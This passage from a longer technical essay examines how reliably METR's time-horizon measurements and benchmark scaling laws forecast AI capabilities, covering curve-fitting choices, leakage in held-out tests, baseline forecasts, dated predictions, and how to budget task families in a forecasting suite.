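| Other reasonable curves | Down by up to 35% | Up by up to 100% |
| Private tasks only | Mostly within 5–10%, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 | Down for most recent systems |
| Correcting for noisy task lengths | Perhaps down 30% (0–60%) | Perhaps up 20% (0–50%) |

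The choice of curve matters because a system occasionally fails a trivial task. Maximum-likelihood fitting, which METR uses, heavily penalises a curve that rates such a failure as very unlikely. If the curve gives a one-minute task a 99.9% chance of success and the system fails it, the penalty is −ln 0.001, or 6.9. If the curve gives it 96%, the penalty is 3.2. A few failures on easy tasks therefore flatten the whole curve, and for a strong system a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR demonstrated this by changing Opus 4.6's results to a pass on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. The altered results are strictly better, so a measure of ability shouldn't have fallen.

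METR tried about a dozen alternatives, including a curve that tops out at 99.5%, curves with thicker tails and a simple rolling average. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Estimates for other systems were generally less sensitive to the choice of method.

To choose among the curves, METR fitted each system's curve with one task family left out, then predicted the system's results on that family. It repeated this for every family and system. Leaving out single tasks would have been too easy a test, because similar tasks from the same family would have stayed in the fit. A logistic curve with one slope for all systems gave the best predictions. Estimating a separate slope for each system adds more noise than information, at least with this many tasks.

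If all systems share the same slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so it can't show that one system is more reliable than another. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was about the same as older models' and concluded that Opus 4.5 mainly excelled at longer tasks. That may be true, but METR's test suggests that some of the difference in slope between systems is noise.

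The 34 public tasks make up 15% of the suite. Opus 4.6's result drops so much without them because they include all the RE-Bench problems, on which the model did unusually well.

The correction for noisy lengths is the least certain of the changes. METR added artificial noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. If doubling the noise raises a horizon by 43%, removing the noise should lower it by 30%. The main reason to expect a drop is that the longest tasks in a noisy list are likely to be overestimates. As a simpler check, METR reduced every length above eight hours to eight. Recent systems' horizons fell by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above eight hours, so a few badly overestimated tasks can't fully explain the high figures.

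METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, above how the data are analyzed. Most of the alternative analyses gave results within its published intervals.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 26 systems with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimates test-takers' abilities and tasks' difficulties together. Their fuller model is

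log-odds of success = αⱼ − βθᵢ

θᵢ = f(log₂ Tᵢ) + ξ(family of i) + εᵢ

Here αⱼ is the ability of system j, θᵢ is the difficulty of task i, and Tᵢ is the time a human takes to do task i. The function f may be nonlinear but never decreases. The term ξ raises or lowers the difficulty of all the tasks in a family together, while ε does so for a single task. The family term ξ is estimated from the data and replaces METR's square-root weights.

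The model also allows for correlation between a system's runs on the same task, and this correlation is strong. In 83% of cases, a system either passed every run on a task or failed every run. Under METR's assumptions, with independent runs and a success rate that depends only on task length, the figure would be about 60%. A system with a true 50% chance of success would pass all or fail all of eight runs less than 1% of the time. Success rates on individual tasks must therefore be much closer to 0% or 100% than task length alone would predict. A system that solves half of all one-hour tasks may solve some of them nearly every time and others almost never. Its 50% horizon mostly reflects which tasks it can do, and only partly how reliably it does a given task.

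The function f turned out to be close to a straight line, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems, whatever their length, so a small gain in ability can move a system's horizon across most of the range. If the log-odds of success fall by 0.8 between 4-minute and 15-minute tasks, a system must raise its success rate on 4-minute tasks from 50% to 69% to move its horizon from 4 to 15 minutes. If the log-odds fall by only 0.2, a rise to 55% is enough. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

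To test their two models, Nguyen and Fithian divided the families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Both models did better than the common-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mainly from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest systems, all three curves nearly coincide, so the new models barely change the estimates of the latest horizons.

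When Nguyen and Fithian put their estimated abilities on METR's scale, the results matched METR's numbers almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), more closely than their own recalculated horizons did. METR's straight-line assumption holds often enough across the whole suite to rank systems well, even where it gives the wrong number of minutes.

Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that describing progress as exponential or slowing requires a scale like degrees Celsius, on which one unit always represents the same amount of improvement. According to Lewis, no measure of AI capability has this property. The flat stretch is an example of this problem with hours of human time. Using estimated ability instead only partly answers the objection, because equal steps in log-odds may not be equal gains either, but each step does correspond to a definite change in success rates.

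The 80% horizons are more disputed than the 50% ones. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argues that they are about ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary a lot in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. In METR's sensitivity study, however, most alternatives raise the 80% horizon. Nguyen and Fithian's model also averages over differences in difficulty, and it stays close to the simpler curves for the strongest systems, which counts against a tenfold error. Because careful reanalyses of the same data disagree about the direction of the correction, the 80% horizon isn't reliable enough to decide anything important.

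### Why the doubling time is steadier than the horizons

The trend is a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the horizon:

log₂ h = a + (release date) / D

D is the doubling time. If every system's horizon is too high by the same factor, the constant a changes but the slope does not, as with an error shared by all systems' scores on the same suite.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this for errors in the human times. METR treats each task length as exact and ignores failed human attempts. When ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the lengths through to the horizons and the trend, the horizons' intervals widened by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, which is in the opposite direction to METR's correction for noise and might partly cancel it. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between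 people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation.

The figures for failed attempts show why. If the oldest systems' horizons had risen by 28% and the newest systems' by 47%, the gap between them would have grown by only 0.2 doublings. GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 are about 6.5 doublings apart, so the estimated pace would rise by 3%.

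An error in level still affects predicted dates. With a doubling time of 131 days, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date of reaching any given horizon by about five months. A tenfold error, which Moss alleges for the 80% horizons, shifts it by 14 months, or by 10 months with the 89-day doubling time that METR estimates for systems since 2024. Moss puts the effect on forecast dates at no more than about a year.

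The doubling time does change when an error grows or shrinks with task length. ErnestScribbler couldn't rule out one such error, which is that METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger engineers, making the long tasks look shorter than they would be for a typical engineer. If each measured doubling in length is really 1.2 doublings, the true doubling time is 109 days instead of 131. If the lengths of the long tasks are overestimated instead, and each measured doubling is really 0.8 doublings, the true doubling time is 164 days. To settle this, METR would have to release data on who attempted which task.

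Changing the suite had a similar effect. The table compares the horizons, in minutes, of systems that METR scored on both versions.

| System | First suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

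On the new suite, the estimates for older systems fell and those for newer ones rose, so the trend line became steeper. The first GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 are 5.7 doublings apart on the old suite and 6.5 on the new one. METR also changed the software that runs the tests, but this made little difference on the same tasks. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but this is weak evidence of stability because METR reused its old results for systems from before 2023.

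Redefining the horizon can change the pace far more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which a system is at least as reliable as the people METR timed. This horizon doubles every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. People also fail more often on longer tasks, so the new horizon is the point where two falling curves cross. If the system's curve has steepness β and the human curve has steepness b, each gain in the system's ability moves the crossing β/(β − b) times as far, in doublings, as it moves the 50% horizon. The two doubling times imply a ratio of 3.6, which the formula gives when the human curve is 72% as steep as the system's. If the curves were almost parallel, the ratio would be very large. A doubling time is thus robust to many errors in measuring a horizon, but it applies only to one definition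 of the horizon.

### Objections to the suite

Other critics accept the arithmetic but object to the tasks. The Decoder, linking to a critique by Shashwat Goel, repeated a complaint that METR's test "only covers 14 samples". The suite had 170 tasks at the time, and the 14 are those in the range of lengths that determined the leading systems' horizons. If Opus 4.5's horizon had depended on 14 tasks alone, with half of them solved, one more success would have raised it by about 60%. The other tasks make the estimate more stable, but only through the assumed shape of the curve. METR hasn't disputed that the data are thin. David Rein, a METR researcher, wrote of the Opus 4.6 result, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

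The suite also resembles the work that developers train AI to do. Nearly all of it is software work that a program can grade, which makes it suitable for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, but warns that all three are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers have deliberately sought improvement and can check answers automatically. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated. Adding more software tasks to the suite would narrow METR's intervals without making the trend any more informative about other work.

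Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the tasks are too artificial to show how soon AI could replace knowledge workers. They involve no other people or agents, seldom limit resources and rarely punish mistakes. METR's original paper had listed these unrealistic features, as Witkin acknowledges. He also objects that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. This casts more doubt on the horizons than on the doubling time, because if the sample were faster or slower than other people by the same factor on short and long tasks, every horizon would shift by that factor and the doubling time would stay the same.

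Marcus wrote *Misplaced panic over AI progress* after METR gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos a horizon of about 16 hours, near the upper end of the suite. In reply to claims that Mythos had "broken" the graph, he pointed out that there was plenty of room left at 80% or 95% success. This is a fair point about how people use the 50% figure, but horizons at those higher success rates are hard to estimate from the existing suite. A 95% horizon depends heavily on the slope and on rare failures at short tasks, the least reliable parts of the fit.

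Data from a developer's own projects give a better idea of how far METR's tasks differ from ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents completed the company's research tasks without help.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A logistic curve through each pair of figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far shorter than the 12 hours METR had estimated for Opus 4.6 in the spring, but the implied doubling time of about five months is not far from METR's. On the same curves, the 80% horizon hardly moved, from 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. All these figures are rough, because each curve rests on only two numbers and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. The slow growth of the 80%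 horizon does agree with Naam's finding, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

Success rates also vary widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. In such a mixture, the time a task takes a human may be a poor guide, on its own, to whether an agent can do it. Nguyen and Fithian cite two studies that found only a weak relation between human time and AI success. METR found this on tasks about understanding videos, and Mertens and colleagues found it in 2026 across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

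In its note on limitations, METR also warns against reading a horizon as a measure of how much AI speeds up research. Converting a horizon into a speedup would require knowing how much time a system with that horizon saves on tasks of each length. METR says this needs much richer data, such as screen recordings or logs from coding tools.

### The November 2026 update

METR responded to several of these objections by changing what it measures. Its update of 20 November 2026, by Kinniment and colleagues, includes longer tasks and some tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, the length of task that the best systems can complete is still growing exponentially where success is easy to verify.

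Results were weaker on the tasks that required judgment. In one, AI models designed new evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But METR rated the newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

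These tasks matter for forecasting because people often use the time-horizon trend to estimate when AI could take over AI research, which includes choosing what to study as well as writing code. If judgment improves more slowly than coding, the trend in verifiable tasks will give dates that are too early for research as a whole. The two verdicts on evaluation design are only two points on a scale without units, so they can't establish how fast judgment is improving. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

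Longer tasks also bring back the problem of the flat stretch. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line with human time beyond 30 hours, the limit of the suite they analysed. If 40-hour and 200-hour tasks are about equally hard for AI systems, a small improvement could make horizons jump fivefold. If difficulty rises steeply instead, horizons could stall while the systems keep getting better. A straight-line fit wouldn't reveal either pattern, so Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing a plot of task difficulty against human time alongside the horizons.

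## Testing the law on systems and tasks it has not seen

A close fit to past results is weak evidence for a law, because very different curves can pass through the same points. Suppose the loss falls as 1.8 + 1.2 × 10^(−0.1x), where x counts tenfold increases in compute. The curve 2.2 + 0.8 × 10^(−0.175x) stays within 0.02 of it from x = 0 to x = 2. At x = 5, the first curve predicts a loss of 2.18 and the second 2.31.

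Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted loss curves to separate samples of 128 training runs each. The curves agreed near the data, but their floors varied widely. The team also compared two positions for a network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal signals in a stable range. Which position looked better at very large scale depended on whether the two designs were fitted with separate floors or a shared one.

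More flexible curves usually fit better, but they can forecast worse. Zhang and colleagues tried a step function that gives each range of compute its own value. It missed its intended coverage by 1.7 percentage points in the period used for fitting and by 2.8 in the next. Their S-curve missed by 1.8 points in the first period and 2.2 in the second.

The usual way to test a scaling law is to set some results aside, fit the law without them, and see how well it predicts them. This works only if those results differ from the fitted data about as much as the ones the forecaster wants to predict.

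### How related results leak across a random split

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, collected 56,143 results from BIG-Bench. Each is one model's score on one task after seeing zero, one, two, three or five worked examples. They trained a small neural network to predict the score from the model family, number of parameters, task and number of examples. On results held out at random, the network explained more than 95% of the variation (R² above 0.95), with a typical error of less than 5 points.

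The test was easy because, for nearly every held-out result, the training data included a result for the same model and task with a different number of examples. It isn't hard to guess a score with two examples from the scores with one and three. The split put 80% of the results into training, so if a model was tested on a task with all five numbers of examples, the chance that none of the other four results ended up in training was 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

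Holding out all of a model family's results on a group of tasks lowered R² to 0.86. The network could still learn from that family's results on other tasks and from other families' results on the same tasks. Three of the six families were variants of one Google series, BIG-G, and two of those appear to be the same models run with different sampling settings.

Predicting the largest model in a series was much harder. R² was 0.70 for the largest GPT-3 model, with a typical error of 13 points, and 0.15 for the largest version of Google's PaLM, with a typical error of 27 points. For PaLM, the network did little better than guessing the model's average score for every task, which would give an R² of zero.

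Leaking a small part of the test data hid most of this failure. When Ye and colleagues used a tenth of PaLM's results to choose the network's settings, but not to train it, R² on the remaining results rose from 0.15 to 0.57.

Leaks can also make sudden jumps look predictable. Modified arithmetic, a task known for abrupt improvement, was among the five easiest to predict under the random split. Ye and colleagues suggest that the network's training data included related results that showed the jump, such as those of another model. A forecaster predicting the first such jump has no related results to learn from.

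### Choosing what to hold out

The right test depends on what the forecast is about.

| Forecast | What to hold out | Results that could leak |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model in a known series | The largest models in that series | Snapshots from those models' own training |
| Next year's systems | Everything released after a cut-off date | Later scores used to estimate earlier systems' abilities |
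| A new developer's systems | One developer's whole line of models | Reworked copies released by other companies |
| Tasks outside the suite | Whole task families | Variants, translations and tasks from the same source |

Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, describe an early handwriting-recognition contest in which the training samples came from US Census workers and the test samples from high-school students. Programs with error rates below 1% on writing like the training samples did much worse on the official test. Yann LeCun later mixed the two sources to make the MNIST dataset, but put each writer's samples in only the training set or only the test set to prevent a leak between them. Mixing the sources removed the difference between old and new data, which a forecaster of future systems can't do.

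Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six forecasting methods on 38 models, which they sorted into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the earlier groups and used it to predict the next one. The most accurate method predicted general ability from the release date and then benchmark scores from ability, with a typical error of 8.2 points for the leading models. Predicting scores directly from compute gave an error of 11.9 points, and predicting them directly from the date gave 12.5.

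Some of the test windows covered only two months, but the team then published forecasts about a year ahead. A backtest gives little evidence of accuracy over longer periods or larger increases in compute than it covered. Testing six methods on a few leading models also tends to make the winner look more accurate than it is, because luck helps determine which method wins.

Leaving out single tasks is a weak test when similar tasks remain, which is why METR left out whole families. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* ranks models by how well they predict the text of expert solutions. It chooses its measure on four of six reasoning benchmarks and tests it on the other two, for every possible pair. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' real rankings, compared with 0.36 for loss on web text. But AIME and HMMT are both mathematics competitions,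 and HMMT is still used to choose the measure in four of the five splits that leave out AIME. Each test also includes the models used to choose the measure.

Related forecasts can make a few tests look like many. Suppose a method's 90% intervals contain the outcome only 70% of the time. If ten forecasts are independent, the chance that all ten intervals contain the outcome is 3%, so a perfect record would be good evidence for the method. If all ten forecasts are for one system and succeed or fail together, the chance is 70%.

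### Simple rules to beat

Two rules take almost no work:

no change: next score = latest score

same gain: next score = latest score + (latest score − previous score)

Suppose two successive systems score 40% and 52%, and the next one scores 61%. Predicting no change from the last score misses by 9 points, and predicting the same gain again misses by 3. A scaling law that predicted 57% would beat the first rule but lose to the second. If the releases aren't evenly spaced, the forecaster should adjust the gain for the time or compute between them. When scores are near 100%, the second rule works better in log-odds. After scores of 80% and 92%, adding the same gain in percentage points gives 104%, while adding it in log-odds gives 97%.

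A forecasting method can look good only because its baseline is poor. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 fixed models on dated material, such as patents and medical papers, and predicted the models' scores on the next year's material. Assuming no change from the latest year's score gave an average error about a third lower than using the average of all earlier years. A complicated method that cut the error by a quarter would beat the long-run average but lose to the no-change forecast. These results come from testing old models on new questions, so they don't show how well the no-change forecast works for new models.

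*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the rest of a training run. Its baselines include repeating the last value and fitting a power law. When it retrains a predictor on past runs, it holds out whole sweeps (sets of related runs) so that the predictor isn't trained on near-copies of the test runs.

### How well compute has predicted task scores

David Owen's *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024) tested extrapolation over a tenfold increase in compute. The average error was 6 percentage points for the overall score on BIG-Bench Hard and 18 points for single BIG-Bench tasks.

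Averaging would be expected to produce a gap of this kind. BIG-Bench Hard has about two dozen tasks. If each had an independent error of 18 points, the error of the average would be

18 / √24 ≈ 3.7 points

Averaging nine independent tasks, each with an error of 18 points, would give the actual error of 6 points, since (18/6)² = 9. By the design-effect formula, 24 tasks are equivalent to nine independent ones if their errors have a correlation of just 0.07. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of tasks would leave an error of nearly 5 points. This estimate is rough because Owen's two figures come from different sets of tasks.

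Forecast errors are correlated across tasks because every task's forecast relies on the same systems and the same estimates of their compute. If a developer's training method is unusually efficient, its systems will probably beat the forecast on most tasks. If someone overestimates a system's compute threefold, nearly all the forecasts for that system will be too high. Thresholds shared across tasks add to the correlation.

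Lourie, Hu and Cho found that only 39% of 46 tasks improved predictably, meaning that scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. This test didn't measure forecast error, and some of the tasks that failed it improve along an S-curve, which another formula might predict. The percentage is also uncertain, because even if the tasks were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 25% to 53%.

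Their finding that trends change with the experimental setup is harder to dismiss. A missing trend can also be an artefact of the setup. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one team's models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range. The trend appeared in another team's models, whose losses covered a wider range.

The most direct reply comes from Apple. For *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, the company's researchers trained models of up to 17 billion parameters. With a fixed ratio of training tokens to parameters, they fitted accuracy Q to compute C with

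−log Q = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores zero. They fitted the law to runs with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A more flexible curve had an average error of 2.5 points, but each curve was more accurate on six of the benchmarks, so it would have been hard to tell in advance which would be better for a given benchmark.

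These errors are small partly because the extrapolation was short. Apple's forecast for ARC-Easy missed by 1.9 points. The model ladder of Bhagia and colleagues missed by 8 and 10 points, but its two target models used roughly 80 and 190 times as much compute as the largest model in the ladder. Apple's researchers also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above random guessing, so their method can't predict when models will start to improve on a task that all of them still fail.

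The Apple results and the 39% are compatible. A developer who controls the training method and chooses suitable benchmarks can forecast accuracy well over short extrapolations, but someone who picks a published benchmark and a published set of models can't count on doing so. Better measurements may extend the range somewhat. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* reports roughly half the error of existing methods when predicting accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute.

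### Dated forecasts and what happened

In December 2020 Lukas Finnveden, in *Extrapolating GPT-N Performance*, extended the trends among the GPT-3 models on language tests such as SuperGLUE and ANLI. He judged that near-perfect scores would take at least a thousand times GPT-3's compute. Within weeks, Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the human average on SuperGLUE with less than 1% of GPT-3's parameters. DeBERTa had trained on the SuperGLUE tasks, while Finnveden was forecasting models that see only a few examples, so the result doesn't refute his curve. But anyone who used the forecast to predict when AI would pass those tests would have been badly misled. The curve is difficult to check because developers moved on to other tests, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 gave no score for SuperGLUE or ANLI.

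About a year ahead, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that scores on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 would reach 87% with the best available scaffolds and 54% with a simple one. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and the best published scores were still about that high in January. The 87% forecast was about 6 points too high. A forecast of no change from 62%, the paper's figure for the best public system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would have been about 19 points too low.

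The forecast for simple scaffolds was 23 points too low. In September 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77% with only a command line and a file editor. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that models trained to reason at length might make their forecasts too cautious. Still, here too the forecast was closer than assuming no change would have been, since their own simple scaffold had scored about 33% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

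On RE-Bench, the team predicted an average score of 0.73, where 1 is the level of a human expert. METR's later results count passes and failures, so they can't be compared directly with this forecast. The forecast date fell between the releases of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and the jump between the two models on these tasks shows how much the date matters. All the team's forecasts used the same estimate of how fast general ability rises with release date, so their successes and failures aren't independent.

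The Epoch Capabilities Index gives a longer trend. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If GPT-5, released in August 2025, was on the trend line, the best score in November 2026 should have been about 167 or 168. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174, about half a year ahead of the trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #195*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched that score, so one developer's specialisation probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

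When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling every 130 days, close to METR's estimate of 131. But the two measures aren't independent, because they cover many of the same systems and both include a lot of software work.

It's too early to say whether the late-2026 releases mark a lasting acceleration. In simulations, the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but the simulated pace changed once and abruptly, while real progress may speed up gradually. Epoch refits the whole index when it adds results, which can slightly change the scores of older models, so a forecaster should save the version used.

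### Finding out why a forecast missed

A forecast can miss because the curve was wrong, because training methods changed, or because the suite ran out of hard tasks. Before looking for the cause, the forecaster should recalculate the forecast with the real inputs, using 10²⁶ operations, for example, if the developer used that many and the original forecast assumed 10²⁵.

If the curve is wrong, it will also fail on larger models trained with the same method, as the ARC forecasts of Bhagia and colleagues did.

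When training methods change, new models score higher than old ones of the same scale. Zhang and colleagues estimated the scores that the best 13-billion-parameter models could reach at different dates. Between the earliest and latest models in their data, the estimate rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. More training data may explain some of the rise, but no law based only on parameter count could have predicted it. A law based on compute stayed within 2 percentage points of its intended coverage from one period to the next on four of their six benchmarks, with mathematics the main exception.

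A suite that runs out of hard tasks makes progress look slower than it is. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest tier in early 2026, while Claude Fable 5 later scored 88%. A successor could gain at most 12 more points on that tier, however much better it was.

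Faulty tasks can further lower the highest score a model can reach. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after finding flawed tests in most of the hard problems it checked. These flaws may partly explain why the best scores stayed below the 87% that Pimpale and colleagues had predicted with a curve that rises to 100%.

Replacing exhausted tests creates a different problem for forecasters, because the same model can score differently on the new version of an index. A forecast of such an index is meaningful only if it specifies the version. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* describes three versions of an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, all released within about a week. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the first version, 57 on the second, which dropped a saturated science test and added new tests, and 53 on the third. Its lead over GPT-6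 Astra shrank from 5 points to zero.

### Warning signs in a published forecast

- The only evidence of accuracy is a high R² or a close fit to the systems used to draw the curve.
- The test set is a random sample, so versions of one model or variants of one task can appear on both sides of the split.
- The forecast reaches further in time or compute than any backtest in the paper.
- The paper doesn't compare its errors with "no change" or "same gain", or compares them only with a long-run average.
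- The paper counts hundreds of successful predictions, but they concern only a few systems from one or two developers.
- The backtest uses information that a real forecaster wouldn't have, such as the new system's scores on other tests.
- The authors tried several curves and report the error of the best one on the same data they used to choose it.
- The newest systems all lie on the same side of the curve.
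- The authors dropped tasks without a clear trend and don't say how much those tasks could change the suite's score.
- The leading systems already solve most of the suite, or the curve rises to 100% although nobody has checked the unsolved tasks for faults.
- The forecast is for an index whose tests change, and the authors don't say which version they mean.

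## Designing a suite that can support a forecast

Designers usually build suites to rank current systems, but a suite that ranks them well can still be a poor basis for predicting how later systems will perform. A forecasting suite needs independent task families, tasks that no system can solve yet, and a way to compare scores across versions of the suite. All of these cost money, so the designer has to decide which to fund first.

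### State which tasks the forecast is about

The designer should first write down the population of tasks that the suite represents, such as "software jobs that a freelancer could do without knowing the company's code". METR had no rigid selection criteria when it revised its suite in January 2026. It regards the shift in difficulty as a natural consequence of this, and says the revision showed how important it is to define the distribution of tasks.

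The definition has to specify what counts as one task and how much help a system gets. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share the work. METR's suite has no tasks in which a person gives feedback along the way, so it can't show whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or doing it alone.

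Results can differ greatly between populations of tasks. METR found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the systems perceived the screen poorly. If horizons in both software and computer use doubled every 131 days, computer use would trail by about two years, so a law fitted to software tasks would give dates about two years too early for computer use, however well it fitted the software data.

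### Buy families before variants

Suppose a new family costs c_F, which covers finding a problem, building its environment and writing a grader. Each task in the family costs a further c_T. With m tasks per family, a budget B pays for B / (c_F + m·c_T) families. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives

effective tasks = B·m / [ (c_F + m·c_T) · (1 + (m − 1)r) ]

where r is the correlation within families. The effective number is largest when its inverse is smallest. Apart from constants, the inverse is

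c_F(1 − r)/m + c_T·r·m

The first term falls as families grow, because more tasks share the fixed cost. The second rises, because extra variants mostly repeat information. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, so the best number of tasks per family is

m = √( (c_F / c_T) × (1 − r)/r )

If setting up a family takes 9 units, each task in it takes 1 more and r = 0.5, the best number of tasks per family is three. The table shows which suites are possible with a budget of 1,200 units.

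| Tasks per family | Families | Tasks | Effective tasks | Standard error at a 50% score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 4.6 points |
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 150 | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 63 | 630 | about 115 | 4.7 points |

The suite with 630 tasks looks the most impressive but is the least precise.

Designers rarely know r in advance, but a rough guess is good enough. If r is 0.2, the best choice is six tasks per family, which gives 240 effective tasks, while three per family gives 214. If r is 0.9, as it was on the DiagnosticIQ maintenance questions, the best choice is one task per family, which gives 120, while three gives 107. In both cases, three per family loses only about 11%. Designers also need more than one task in at least some families to measure r.

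The best number of tasks per family depends on how long the tasks are, because timing people on long tasks is expensive. Suppose a family costs $9,000 to set up, and four people paid $150 an hour attempt each task. Timing them costs $600 for a one-hour task and $60,000 for a 100-hour task. With r = 0.5, the formula gives about four tasks per family for the short tasks and 0.4 for the long ones. The designer should therefore build one long task per family and spend the rest of the money on new families.

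### Spread the thresholds beyond the best current system

A suite's curve follows the distribution of its tasks' thresholds, so it climbs steadily if the thresholds are evenly spaced on the scale that the law uses. Equal steps in human time don't guarantee this, because Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. If a suite had equal numbers of tasks for each doubling of length from one minute to 16 hours, almost 40% of them would fall in that range and have nearly the same threshold.

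Designers also tend to choose tasks of similar difficulty. METR says that, like most benchmark developers, it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. This keeps a benchmark useful, but it leaves few tasks to test a forecast for later years.

The longer a suite has to last, the longer its longest tasks should be. With a doubling time of 131 days, horizons grow about 48-fold in two years. If the best current system has a horizon of 16 hours, a suite meant to last two years should include tasks that take a person up to about 760 hours, or 19 working weeks. At five families per doubling, covering the range from 16 to 760 hours takes 28 families, on which nearly every current system will fail. Those families hardly improve the current fit, but the forecaster needs them to test it on much stronger systems.

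A suite can saturate quickly. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the suite released in January as nearly saturated, and METR now warns on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee guessed that horizons on such tasks would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, and doubted that colleagues could make new tasks fast enough to measure them.

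Open-ended tasks with a continuous score can raise a suite's ceiling. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models, each allowed up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. Two made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%.

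This kind of score can keep rising as long as improvements are possible. But the experiment used only one problem, so it counts as a single family. To forecast from expenditure horizons, METR would need many such contests, each with its own estimate of human costs.

### Reliability near 100% needs a much larger suite

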